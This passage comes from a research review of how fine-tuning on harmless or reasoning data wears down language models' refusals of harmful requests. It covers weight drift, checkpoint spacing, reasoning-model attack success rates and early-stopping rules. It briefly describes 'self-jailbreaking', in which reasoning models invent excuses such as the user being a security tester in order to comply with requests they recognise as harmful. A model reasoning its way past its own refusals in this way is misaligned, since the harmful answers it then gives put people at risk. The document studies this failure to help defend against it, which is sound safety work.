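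In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved steadily along both danger directions and hardly at all along the safety direction. The models' safety did not decline at the same rate. On Dolly, Qwen's displacement along the danger directions grew from 0 to about 6 while its average safety score, assigned by a reward model, fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell below 1. Qwen and Llama-2 followed this two-phase pattern on both datasets. Llama-3.1 followed it on Dolly, but its score declined more evenly on Alpaca.

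Wang and colleagues connect the two phases to the safety basin, since the model tolerates moderate drift and then deteriorates quickly. This is better evidence than results from adding noise to the weights, because it follows the path the weights take during benign training. But the second phase stretches over many checkpoints, so the decline is steep rather than sudden.

The danger directions may partly reflect what supervised fine-tuning does to any model, whatever the data. Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for both the danger directions and the benign runs, but preference training for the safety direction, so some of the shared movement could come from the training method. A direction built in the same way from 3,000 harmless examples would be a useful control. The danger directions do capture something relevant, since safety fell consistently when Wang and colleagues shifted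 the original weights straight along one.

The study also shows that the number of training steps is a poor measure of how far a model moves. As the Alpaca subset grew from 3,000 to 50,000 examples, Qwen's final displacement along one danger direction rose only from about 8 to about 12. If all these runs lasted ten epochs, the largest took almost 17 times as many steps as the smallest but moved about 1.5 times as far. The final safety score still fell from 3.8 to −0.3, so a small increase in displacement came with a large loss of safety, as it did late in the Dolly run.

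### A separate threshold for each request

Both pictures can be right if each request has its own breaking point. Suppose training gradually lowers the probability that an answer to one harmful request opens with a refusal, and a single compliant opening has the remaining probability. At temperature 0, the model still refuses every time as the refusal's share falls from 0.95 to 0.51, because a refusal remains the likelier opening. At 0.49 it complies. A steady change inside the model thus becomes a sudden change in its answer. (At temperature 1, the same request would show a gradual decline over repeated samples.)

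*RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples rather than on harmless data. As the model's internal response to harmful requests moved steadily away from the directions associated with refusal during training, the attack success rate (ASR) rose.

Call the dose at which request i flips its threshold, Dᵢ. The refusal rate at dose D is then

R(D) = share of requests with Dᵢ > D

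The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect. In both columns, the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 500 steps. The standard deviation is 200 steps in the first column and 20 in the second.

| Step | Refusal rate, spread-out thresholds | Refusal rate, bunched thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100% |
| 300 | 84% | 100% |
| 400 | 69% | 100% |
| 450 | 60% | 99% |
| 500 | 50% | 50% |
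| 550 | 40% | 1% |
| 600 | 31% | 0% |
| 700 | 16% | 0% |

In both columns, each request flips abruptly from refusal to compliance, but the overall refusal rate falls gradually in the first column and sharply in the second. The drop from 90% to 10% takes about 510 steps in the first and about 50 in the second.

In benign fine-tuning, the thresholds are probably well spread out along the training path, with many of them beyond the end of a typical run. If they were tightly bunched, few runs would happen to stop partway through the drop in refusal, and most models would end up refusing almost everything or almost nothing. Published runs often end in between, as the default Dolly runs and the 20-epoch runs on code did.

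Random noise may make refusals fail at similar doses because it disturbs every part of the model at once, including whatever mechanism all refusals share. Benign training might weaken refusals of one kind of request long before another. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it with little extra work by recording the dose of noise or training at which the model stops refusing each request. If the same refusals fail first in both experiments, noise would at least be a useful guide to which refusals are fragile.

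The simple formula for R(D) no longer applies to runs in which safety recovers. A threshold is a boundary in weight space, and a training path can cross it and come back, so a request may have several flipping points.

### How far apart to save checkpoints

Measuring refusal once per epoch can miss the whole decline. In another invented example, a model refuses 100 harmful requests before training and is then trained for three epochs of 390 steps each. It stops refusing 20 of the requests at evenly spaced points between steps 20 and 80, and keeps refusing the rest. The measured refusal rate is 80% at the end of all three epochs.

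If refusals fell in a straight line from the starting rate of 100% to the first of these points, the model would lose about one every 20 steps. A developer who stopped at step 100 would therefore expect it to keep 95 of its 100 refusals, but it would already be down to 80. Checkpoints every 20 steps would have shown the fall, with refusal rates of 100%, 93%, 87% and 80% at steps 20, 40, 60 and 80.

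Real declines can happen this early. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that the attack success rate (ASR) sometimes levels off after as few as 100 training examples, or seven steps per epoch at a batch size of 16. In some such experiments, however, the researchers had picked the examples because they damage safety. *Safety Offset Learning* used specially built harmless data and found that harmful compliance in some runs rose early and then fell partway back, all within 300 steps.

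Wang and colleagues' checkpoints, 150 steps apart, were close enough for their runs because their learning rate was only 5 × 10⁻⁶. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained with LoRA, but at a peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, 40 times as high. 3,000 steps at the lower rate have the same summed learning rate as 75 steps at the higher rate, or about a sixth of an epoch on GSM8K. This comparison is crude, but it shows how a decline that takes thousands of steps in one study could happen before the first measurement in another.

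A sensible first pass would test the model at steps 0, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, and then at regular intervals. This concentrates the tests early in training, where the curve is least known. If the refusal rate drops between steps 80 and 160, the researcher can train again with the same seed and save more checkpoints in that interval. With LoRA, it is easier to save every checkpoint during the first run and test more of them later, because each one need hold only the small added matrices.

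Sampling error limits how closely checkpoints can usefully be spaced. In the example, the refusal rate falls by a third of a percentage point per step between steps 20 and 80. If a paired comparison has a 3-point margin of error, checkpoints less than about nine steps apart will rarely show a clear difference. A researcher needs more requests as well as more checkpoints to locate a sharper drop.

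## What reasoning fine-tuning runs show about dose

Reasoning fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals, in at least one case after training on only 1,000 examples. Researchers know little about how quickly this happens, because in most studies they test the model only before and after training. In many, they download a finished reasoning model and compare it with its starting model instead of running the training themselves.

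### What two measurements can show

If a model's attack success rate (ASR) rises from 10% to 20% over 4,000 steps, the rate could have climbed steadily, jumped all at once, or peaked above 20% and partly fallen back. We therefore can't tell from the starting and ending scores alone whether stopping sooner would have helped.

Measuring refusal before and after a run gives an upper limit on the dose needed to cause a loss. If a model no longer refuses after a 300-step run, 300 steps were enough for that model on those data. Large losses after short runs are therefore the most informative. An unchanged score is weaker evidence, since refusals may have fallen and recovered during the run.

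Several before-and-after comparisons could also form a curve, with one point from each run, if the runs used the same starting model, data, recipe and safety test and differed only in training length.

### Large losses from a small dataset

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested released reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on the 313 harmful requests of StrongREJECT. They fixed the thinking at 500 tokens and had a judge model rate only the final answers. The starting models had ASRs below 5%, while their reasoning versions had ASRs of 60% to 95%.

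One of the reasoning models was s1.1, whose developers used supervised training on 1,000 worked solutions to science problems and puzzles. Such a small dataset limits the dose. The number of steps depends on the developers' settings, but at a batch size of 16, one epoch would take about 63 steps and ten would take 625. By comparison, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR rose by only 13 points after about 2,335 steps on GSM8K's short solutions. Long reasoning traces may do more damage per step, partly because each step covers many more tokens, although the two results also come from different models and safety tests.

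The other models in the comparison can't show how refusal loss changes with dose, because their training methods differ. Some learned to reason through supervised training, some through reinforcement learning alone, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning through both. A reinforcement learning step uses answers the model has just written, so it can't be counted as the same dose as a supervised step on fixed solutions.

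The reasoning models could still identify harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them whether each StrongREJECT request was safe or unsafe, they answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. However, every request in the set is harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 100%. The thinking traces are better evidence. Many contained what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, in which the model invents an excuse for complying, for example that the user might be a security tester. In more than 85% of these cases, the trace also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

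If training leaves this knowledge intact and changes only what the model does with it, a small dose could plausibly be enough to cause refusal loss. The model could still recognize harmful requests and would only have to start answering them as it answers everything else. The before-and-after results cannot test this conjecture because they do not show how quickly refusal is lost.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared three reasoning models that they say all started from the 32-billion-weight Qwen instruction model. They tested the models on 1,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails and classified the answers with a model trained for that dataset. The table also gives accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

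| Model | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 60.4% |

With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on each harm score is about 3 points, so the differences are far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues observe that harm increased with reasoning accuracy, but this relates harm to what the models learned, not to how long they trained. The pattern also comes from three models whose developers used different data, so the content of the solutions could explain both the harm and the accuracy.

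### Seven runs with known settings

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the models themselves and listed their settings. Their main runs used LoRA on 10,000 examples from AM-DeepSeek, a set of distilled traces (worked solutions written by another model). The examples cover mathematics, code and general reasoning, and average 2,408 tokens. To test safety, they gave the models the 300 requests in HEx-PHI, a set assembled by Qi and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini scored the final answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

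The harmfulness rate rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. The choice of requests can't easily explain these increases. After training, scores changed on 99 of the 300 requests for the 3B model and 97 for the 7B model. Even if all of these had switched between safe and harmful, the paired margin of error would be about 6.4 points, well below the increases of 10.3 and 12.0 points. Each result comes from a single training seed, so how much the results would vary between runs is unknown.

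Zhu and colleagues also trained the 3B model on MetaMathQA, a set of step-by-step mathematics solutions without marked thinking sections. They then used AM-DeepSeek to train Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B and, in two runs, Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the dose in all seven runs. The summed learning rates are calculated on the assumption that each schedule decayed to zero.

| Model and data | Examples × epochs | Batch size | Steps | Peak rate | Summed rate | Harmfulness rate |
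|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AM-DeepSeek | 10,000 × 3 | 8 | 3,750 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.09 | 10.0% → 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AM-DeepSeek | 10,000 × 4 | 16 | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 | 13.3% → 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MetaMathQA | 10,000 × 3 | 8 | 3,750 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.09 | 10.0% → 12.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, AM-DeepSeek | 24,337 × 3 | 8 | 9,126 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.23 | 12.7% → 5.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B, AM-DeepSeek | 24,337 × 3 | 8 | 9,126 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.23 | 34.0% → 30.7% |
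| Qwen2.5-14B, run 1 | 24,000 × 3 | 2 | 36,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 | 7.0% → 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, run 2 | 10,000 × 5 | 8 | 6,250 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.16 | 7.0% → 4.7% |

The step counts in the top two rows are uncertain. The paper lists batch sizes of 8 and 16 for these runs, and gradient accumulation over 8 batches. If the listed batch sizes don't already include the accumulation, the runs took only about 469 and 313 steps. The larger counts in the table are more likely, for two reasons. The 7B run had 94 warm-up steps, which would be 30% of a 313-step run. And the MetaMathQA run, which the paper calls matched, accumulated 8 batches of one example each, for an effective batch size of 8.

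On either reading, the run with the smallest dose had the largest increase in harm, and the run with the largest dose had no increase. The first 14B run had about 38 times the summed learning rate of the 3B run and about 115 times that of the 7B run. Multiplying the peak rate by the square root of the number of steps narrows these gaps, but the same runs still have the smallest and largest doses. Anyone who plotted the seven runs as one curve would conclude that more reasoning training makes models safer.

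The runs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of dose. The 14B model was safer to begin with, and its first run used weights compressed to 4 bits and tiny batches. Gemma and Ministral come from other developers, who presumably taught them to refuse in different ways. Even the two runs with clear losses differ in model size, epochs, batch size and learning rate, so the slightly larger increase for the 7B model can't be attributed to any one of these.

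The cleanest comparison is between the MetaMathQA run and the 3B run on AM-DeepSeek. They used the same model, number of examples, epochs and learning rate, and probably the same number of steps, but harm rose by 2.7 points with MetaMathQA and 10.3 with AM-DeepSeek. The number of steps therefore doesn't determine refusal loss, even for one model. Zhu and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in more than the thinking sections. If MetaMathQA's solutions are shorter, the model also trained on fewer tokens.

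### What the null results mean

The five runs in the lower rows are null results only under the definition Zhu and colleagues use for reasoning-induced misalignment, which requires safety to get worse while reasoning holds steady or improves. A run that loses reasoning ability doesn't meet this definition, however its refusals change.

Three of the five models scored lower on reasoning benchmarks after fine-tuning. After training on MetaMathQA, the 3B model's GPQA accuracy fell from 29.7% to 24.8%, though its harmfulness rate still rose a little. Gemma's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 11.7% to 6.3%. Ministral's fell from 26.3% to 2.9%, and its GPQA accuracy fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. Lost ability may therefore explain the lower harmfulness rates of Gemma and Ministral. This is more plausible because, when Zhu and colleagues sorted other models' responses by type,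 they counted as refusals the repetitive reasoning loops that the token limit cut off.

Lower scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, don't necessarily show a loss of safety, because the test allows only 16 tokens for an answer and marks missing answers as wrong. A model that has learned to think before answering could run out of tokens before it chose an option. This may have contributed to the fall in Ministral's accuracy from 68.5% to 35.8% and in the 3B model's from 69.1% to 57.9%.

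The 14B runs are more convincing, because GPQA accuracy rose from 38.4% to 46.7% in one and 44.2% in the other, and harm did not increase. They are also the table's closest comparison of doses on one model. The harmfulness rates after 36,000 and 6,250 steps differ by only five requests out of 300, although the learning rate, amount of data and numerical precision also differed.

Yet the 14B model almost never wrote a marked thinking section after training, even on mathematics and science questions, although every training example contained one. Zhu and colleagues found one such section in 300 responses to harmful requests after 5,000 steps, and again one in 300 at the end of training. Until someone explains why the model didn't pick up the most visible feature of its training examples, the 14B results are weak evidence that larger models withstand reasoning training better.

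### Training or thinking?

When the starting model answers directly and the trained model writes out long reasoning first, a before-and-after comparison combines the effect of the changed weights with the effect of the reasoning text. That text can weaken refusal even without training.

Qwen3 models can answer with or without thinking, so researchers can measure the effect of the thinking text alone. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on HEx-PHI, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Turning thinking on raised the harmfulness rate from 15.4% to 22.9% for the 4B model, from 9.8% to 15.7% for the 8B model, from 7.6% to 23.1% for the 32B model, and from 7.4% to 14.1% for a 30B model that uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token. These increases of 6 to 15 points are about as large as those Zhu and colleagues found after thousands of training steps.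 Latif and colleagues found smaller differences on other requests, such as a rise from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7B model and from 16.4% to 18.9% for the 4B model.

In the runs with clear losses, harm was concentrated in the responses with thinking. Before training, neither model wrote marked thinking sections. Afterwards, the 3B model wrote them for 46% of the harmful requests and the 7B model for 60%. Zhu and colleagues judged 41.7% and 39.2% of those responses harmful, compared with 1.9% and 4.2% of the responses without thinking. The overall rate for the 3B model is therefore approximately

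0.46 × 41.7% + 0.54 × 1.9% ≈ 20%

and almost all of it comes from the first term.

This doesn't prove that thinking caused the harm. The rate for responses without thinking is far below the models' starting rates of 10.0% and 13.3%. The models may therefore have kept giving short refusals to the most obviously harmful requests and started thinking mainly on the doubtful ones. A researcher could separate the two effects by making the trained model answer every request both with and without thinking.

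Training also appears to change the model before it writes any thoughts. Yong and Bach measured how strongly a model's internal state at the last token of a harmful request pointed towards compliance. The value was strongly negative for the Qwen model from which s1.1-7B was fine-tuned and strongly positive for s1.1-7B itself. In the models they tested, 40% to 80% of successful attacks had no self-jailbreaking sentence in the thinking, so invented excuses can't explain all of the refusal loss. Yan and colleagues found that, with thinking turned off, the internal signal separating refusals from compliance in Qwen3-4B was 44% weaker after training on GSM8K.

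If much of the harm comes with the habit of thinking, the ASR should climb as more responses include thinking and level off once that share stops growing. A model could pick up the habit early in training, well before its reasoning improves. Recording the share of responses with thinking at each checkpoint would take almost no extra work and would show whether the ASR rises with it.

### Shorter runs and eight checkpoints

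Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned eight models on three mathematics datasets, using LoRA with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32. After seven epochs on MATH401 (401 arithmetic problems), or about 88 steps, the models' average harmfulness rate rose by 0.9 points. It rose by 1.0 points after seven epochs on MATH500 (500 varied problems), or about 109 steps, and by about 5 points after three epochs on GSM8K, or about 700 steps.

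They suggest that harder problems do more damage because they draw out a wider range of reasoning. But GSM8K, which they label the hardest of the three, consists of elementary-school word problems, while MATH500 includes topics such as polar coordinates. The GSM8K runs also had six to eight times as many steps. The average increase is 0.7 to 1.1 points per 100 steps on all three datasets, so dose explains the pattern at least as well as difficulty does.

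Results varied widely between models around these averages. Qwen3-4B's rate rose by 12.2, 10.5 and 8.7 points, with the smallest rise after the longest run. Mistral-7B's fell by 2.6 points on MATH401 and rose by 11.3 on GSM8K. With 300 requests, a rate of around 15% has a margin of error of 4 points, and about half of the individual changes are smaller than that. The results are compatible with a steady loss of refusal per training step but don't establish one.

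Two further experiments held the type of problem constant. In one, Yan and colleagues kept the GSM8K stories but replaced the questions with ones that only required copying a phrase. The average harmfulness rate hardly changed (−0.05 points, against +5.27 for the original questions), which suggests that reasoning matters, not just exposure to the problem text. However, the copied answers were only a sentence long, so each step contained fewer tokens. In two models, most of the increase occurred even without reasoning. Mistral-7B's rate rose by 7.2 points on the copying task and 11.3 on the original, and the larger Mixtral-8x7B's by 13.3 and 16.6.

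The other experiment used long chains of thought for GSM8K problems, which GPT-4o-mini edited into two versions of similar length. One version contained shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, and the other avoided them. The answers stayed correct in both. Qwen3-4B's harmfulness rate rose by 22.2 points after training on the version with shortcuts and fell by 5.7 after training on the version without them. For Phi-3.5-Mini, the rise was 21.3 points and the fall was 6.8. Five of the eight models became less harmful after training on the version without shortcuts, though Mixtral's rate still rose by 29.2 points. For some models, the style of reasoning in the training data can determine whether a similar amount of training raises or lowers harmfulness.

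Yan and colleagues saved eight checkpoints during the GSM8K training, which is the closest any of these studies comes to a dose curve. They don't list the harmfulness rate at each checkpoint, but they report how it correlated with other measurements, including KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities on the training task have moved from the original model's. Harmfulness increased with KL divergence for OLMo2-1B (a correlation of 0.89) and Qwen3-4B (0.70), was almost unrelated to it for Phi-3.5-Mini (0.13), and decreased with it for Mistral-7B (−0.80). With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so only the OLMo2 and Mistral results are significant, and they have opposite signs.

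Mistral ended training with a harmfulness rate well above where it started. If the distance grew throughout training, the rate must have been higher at the early checkpoints than at the late ones. That would fit an early jump followed by a partial recovery, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues found in their five-epoch runs. But a correlation can't show when harm peaked or how high it rose.

These checkpoints also come from training on GSM8K's short solutions. None of the comparisons described here measures refusal at several checkpoints of a run on long chains of thought, or repeats such a run at several learning rates with everything else fixed. They therefore don't show how refusal changes with training length or learning rate in the kind of training that produced s1.1.

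The dose in these runs is also difficult to compare with the dose in Zhu and colleagues' runs. The peak learning rate is a fifth of the rate Zhu and colleagues used for Qwen2.5-3B. But Yan and colleagues used a variant of LoRA that divides α by the square root of the rank, which gives a scaling factor of 64/√32, or about 11, compared with 1 in Zhu and colleagues' runs.

### The stages of OLMo 3

Developers of reasoning models usually train in several stages, and some release a checkpoint after each. Latif and colleagues used these checkpoints to follow the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models through training. OLMo 3's developers trained two branches from the same base model, an Instruct branch that answers directly and a Think branch that reasons first. Each branch went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of final answers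 that the judge labelled unsafe on SORRY-Bench and on AILuminate, a set of 1,200 harmful requests.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

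Supervised fine-tuning made both branches much safer than the base model. Preference training then raised the unsafe rate in both, and reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. The Instruct model was safest after supervised fine-tuning, the first of its three stages. Its unsafe rate on AILuminate later rose from 4.8% to 9.8%, which is well outside the sampling error, but the net changes in the Think branch after supervised fine-tuning are small enough to be due to chance.

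These stages can't be treated as increasing doses of the same training, because each has its own data and objective. Latif and colleagues give the same reason for not attributing the higher unsafe rates in the Think branch to reasoning training. The base model also had not yet learned to refuse reliably, so the early drop shows the model becoming safer.

The training objective alone may matter a great deal. The OLMo 3 family includes five "RL-Zero" models, trained by reinforcement learning with different goals. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 10.3% for the model trained on instruction following, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general tasks.

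## Whether early stopping keeps safety at little cost in accuracy

Early stopping would solve much of the problem if a model learned its task before it stopped refusing harmful requests. The claim is that some checkpoint has most of the final accuracy gain but less than half of the final refusal loss. If so, a developer could use that checkpoint without extra data or a new training method.

Two fractions quantify the claim. They use A, the accuracy on held-out task problems, and H, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. The subscripts 0, t and T mark the model before fine-tuning, at the checkpoint and at the planned end of the run.

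accuracy gain kept = (A_t − A_0) / (A_T − A_0)

refusal loss avoided = (H_T − H_t) / (H_T − H_0)

If accuracy and harm both rise in proportion to training, stopping halfway keeps 50% of the accuracy gain and avoids 50% of the added harm. These two percentages then add up to 100% at every checkpoint, and stopping early only trades accuracy for safety. Early stopping does better than that at checkpoints where the sum exceeds 100%.

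Either fraction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. In the GSM8K runs by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness rate was 6.80% before training and 7.03% at the most accurate checkpoint, a difference of about four requests out of 1,840. If the rate had reached 10% partway through, the "refusal loss avoided" at that point would have been −1,291%. When the final model is safer than the original, there is no loss to avoid, so the fraction has no useful meaning.

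### Short solutions in mathematics and code

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* provides the most favorable test of early stopping because its models lose safety steadily over 20 epochs. The paper reports attack success rates (ASRs) after 5, 10 and 20 epochs, but task scores only before training and after 5 epochs. We can therefore calculate how much safety loss is avoided by stopping at epoch 5, but only the minimum share of the task gain that is kept. Since no score can exceed 100%, that minimum is the gain at epoch 5 divided by the difference between 100% and the starting score.

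The mathematics score is the share of correct answers on GSM8K. The code score is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's database query shares with a reference query.

| Model and data | Score before | Score at epoch 5 | Gain kept at epoch 5 | Loss avoided at epoch 5 | Loss avoided at epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 76.7% | 84.9% | at least 35% | 53% | 39% |
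| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 28.5% | 51.5% | at least 32% | 68% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 70.6% | 80.9% | at least 35% | 88% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 26.4% | 98.3% | at least 98% | 38% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B, code | 12.8% | 85.6% | at least 83% | 72% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 78.3% | 99.3% | at least 97% | 63% | 33% |

On code, stopping at epoch 5 preserves safety in Mistral and Qwen with little loss of accuracy. Llama had also made nearly all of its accuracy gain by then, but most of its refusal loss had already happened.

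On mathematics, stopping at epoch 5 avoided more than half of the refusal loss in all three models. It also kept more than half of the accuracy gain, unless final accuracy reached about 93% for Llama, 75% for Mistral or 91% for Qwen. The paper reports that accuracy kept rising with longer training, but also that Llama's accuracy under the paper's own safety method stayed above 84% at every epoch, close to plain fine-tuning. If plain fine-tuning ended near 85%, stopping at epoch 5 kept almost all of Llama's gain.

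These fractions are less precise than they look. For Llama on mathematics, the final refusal loss was 13 points, measured on about 330 requests. If errors at different checkpoints are independent, the 53% has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points.

The fractions also depend on the length of the full run, and planning a longer run can make early stopping look better. Stopping Llama's mathematics run at epoch 5 avoided 53% of the refusal loss compared with training for 20 epochs, but only 23% compared with training for 10. The paper's main experiments use five epochs, so the table mostly shows the harm of training four times as long as that. A much better stopping point may exist before epoch 5, but the paper has no measurements there.

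### When the last epoch is the better choice

The runs by Vishnubhotla and colleagues are the main evidence against early stopping. Task accuracy rose throughout training for nearly all models and tasks, and was usually highest in the last epoch. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. Stopping at the first sign of refusal loss would therefore have produced a less accurate and less safe model than finishing the training.

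In these runs, the usual practice of keeping the most accurate checkpoint worked well without any safety test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that better task performance benefits safety, but did not test this. Stopping earlier might still have preserved more refusals in Llama-3.2-1B, whose compliance generally rose even as its harmfulness fell.

The same paper is one of the few to show how much accuracy is lost when a checkpoint is chosen for safety. It tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the weights after LoRA training. SafeLoRA uses the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned base version as a guide to safety. If a layer's LoRA update differs too much from that guide, SafeLoRA projects the update onto it. For each model and task, the paper reports the most accurate and the safest SafeLoRA checkpoints. Each cell below gives accuracy, then harmfulness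 rate.

| Model and data | Before training | Most accurate checkpoint | Safest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.9%, 5.1% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 44.4%, 6.8% | 81.6%, 5.9% | 71.0%, 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Science10k | 48.1%, 5.1% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Science10k | 23.7%, 6.8% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

On GSM8K, the most accurate checkpoints were already safer than the original models. Choosing the safest checkpoint instead lowered Llama's harmfulness by less than a point and lost 83% of its accuracy gain. On Science10k, the safest checkpoints kept 90% of the accuracy gain for Llama and 84% for Qwen, and were less harmful than the original models. Choosing the safest checkpoint was therefore worthwhile only where the most accurate one had become less safe than the original model.

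The checkpoints differed in LoRA rank and layers as well as epochs, so these figures don't isolate the effect of stopping early. The safest of the 20 checkpoints was also selected and scored on the same requests, so its score is partly due to luck.

### Long chains of thought

GSM8K solutions are much shorter than the reasoning traces that Zhu and colleagues used, which average 2,408 tokens. Vishnubhotla and colleagues list an average of 288 tokens for GSM8K solutions, but they probably counted characters, since their average of 4.38 for BoolQ matches the lengths of the words "True" and "False". The traces are therefore at least eight times as long. A model trained on such traces must learn a new way of answering as well as the content of one task, and this may take more or less training than the refusal loss it causes.

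The two fractions can't be calculated without refusal rates at successive checkpoints of a long-chain run, so the claim remains untested for this kind of training.

The accuracy gains in the runs by Zhu and colleagues were too small to show whether early stopping would have kept them, even if more checkpoints had been measured. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 29.7% to 28.6% and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 33.3% to 35.7%, but with 448 questions, each score has a margin of error of more than 4 points. On the 2024 AIME, gains of 1.6 and 0.4 points were within the variation between repeated tests. Because these models lost 10 to 12 points of safety for little measurable improvement in accuracy, the best choice might have been not to train them.

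The s1.1 recipe would make a much better test of early stopping. Huang and colleagues found that its 32-billion-parameter version scored 18 points higher than its starting model on GPQA and gave harmful answers 44 percentage points more often. Both changes are large, which would make it easier to measure what fraction of each has occurred by a given checkpoint. The training set has only 1,000 examples, so frequent checkpoints would take little compute.

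Early stopping may fail for reasoning training. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) states that reasoning usually requires longer training and larger weight changes than following instructions does, so methods that restrict the changes often don't work. If so, a checkpoint early enough to preserve refusals might not reason much better than the original model. But the paper offers this as background, not as a result of its own experiments. The large effect of s1.1's 1,000 examples also suggests that some reasoning gains need little data, though the same examples were enough to remove most refusals.

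### A checkpoint is not a finished short run

Early stopping can mean taking a checkpoint from a long run or planning a shorter run from the start. These produce different models if the learning rate decays. Suppose the rate falls in a straight line from η to zero over T steps, and a developer takes the checkpoint after a fraction f of them. Ignoring warm-up, the summed learning rate at that point is

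η × T × (f − f²/2)

A complete run of the same number of steps, f × T, with its own decay to zero has a sum of

η × T × f/2

If the learning rate decays linearly to zero, a checkpoint taken a fraction f of the way through a run has received 2 − f times the summed learning rate of a complete run with the same peak rate and the same number of steps as the checkpoint. For example, the checkpoint after one epoch of a five-epoch run has received 1.8 times the summed learning rate of a complete one-epoch run.

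The checkpoint's last updates were also large, at 80% of the peak learning rate, so its weights may still be oscillating around a good solution. The complete short run ends with small updates that let the weights settle, which often improves accuracy. These small updates might also help restore refusals, if the falling learning rate caused the recovery in later epochs.

In the experiments of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the learning rate was still about 84% of its peak after the first epoch and 63% after the second, when harmfulness was high. Their results suggest that taking an early checkpoint from a long run is risky, but a complete run of one or two epochs might have been safer.

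A developer can find out without repeating the whole run by resuming training from the early checkpoint and lowering the learning rate quickly to zero over a small number of extra steps. Testing the model before and after this short decay would also help separate the effect of the schedule from that of the number of epochs.

### A stopping rule that tracks both measures

Developers normally use early stopping to prevent overfitting. Training stops when the loss on held-out examples of the task, called the validation loss, begins to rise. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that developers usually choose training settings by validation loss or accuracy. Neither is measured on harmful requests. Two checkpoints with the same validation loss can refuse such requests at very different rates, so stopping based on validation loss preserves refusals only by chance.

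Validation loss can also be a poor guide to accuracy. A model may solve more problems while becoming much more confident in its wrong answers, which raises the loss. A rule based on loss would then stop the run while accuracy was still improving.

A better rule needs held-out task problems, harmful requests, and harmless prompts that look suspicious. It also needs a second set of harmful requests for the final test. The developer could then proceed as follows:

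1. Before training, measure the original model and set a limit on the rise in unsafe answers, such as 3 percentage points.
2. Train to the planned end and save checkpoints, with the closest spacing at the start. Stopping as soon as a checkpoint exceeds the limit could end the run at a temporary peak.
3. Reject any checkpoint whose rise in unsafe answers, plus its margin of error, exceeds the limit. Also reject checkpoints that write incoherent answers or refuse many more of the harmless prompts.
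4. Choose the most accurate remaining checkpoint. If several are too close to separate, take the safest of them.
5. Resume training from that checkpoint for a short decay of the learning rate, then repeat the tests.
6. Test the finished model once on the second set of harmful requests.

If every useful checkpoint fails at step 3, stopping early can't meet the limit, and the developer has to change the training itself.

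The rule needs a fairly large safety test. Suppose the responses to 6% of the harmful requests change from safe to unsafe or back between the original model and a checkpoint. With 300 requests, the margin of error on the change in the unsafe response rate is 2.8 points, so a checkpoint could pass a 3-point limit only if the measured rise in that rate was close to zero. With 1,000 requests, the margin falls to 1.5 points. For a reasoning model, the developer should also track the share of responses that reach a final answer.

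### Training longer at a lower rate

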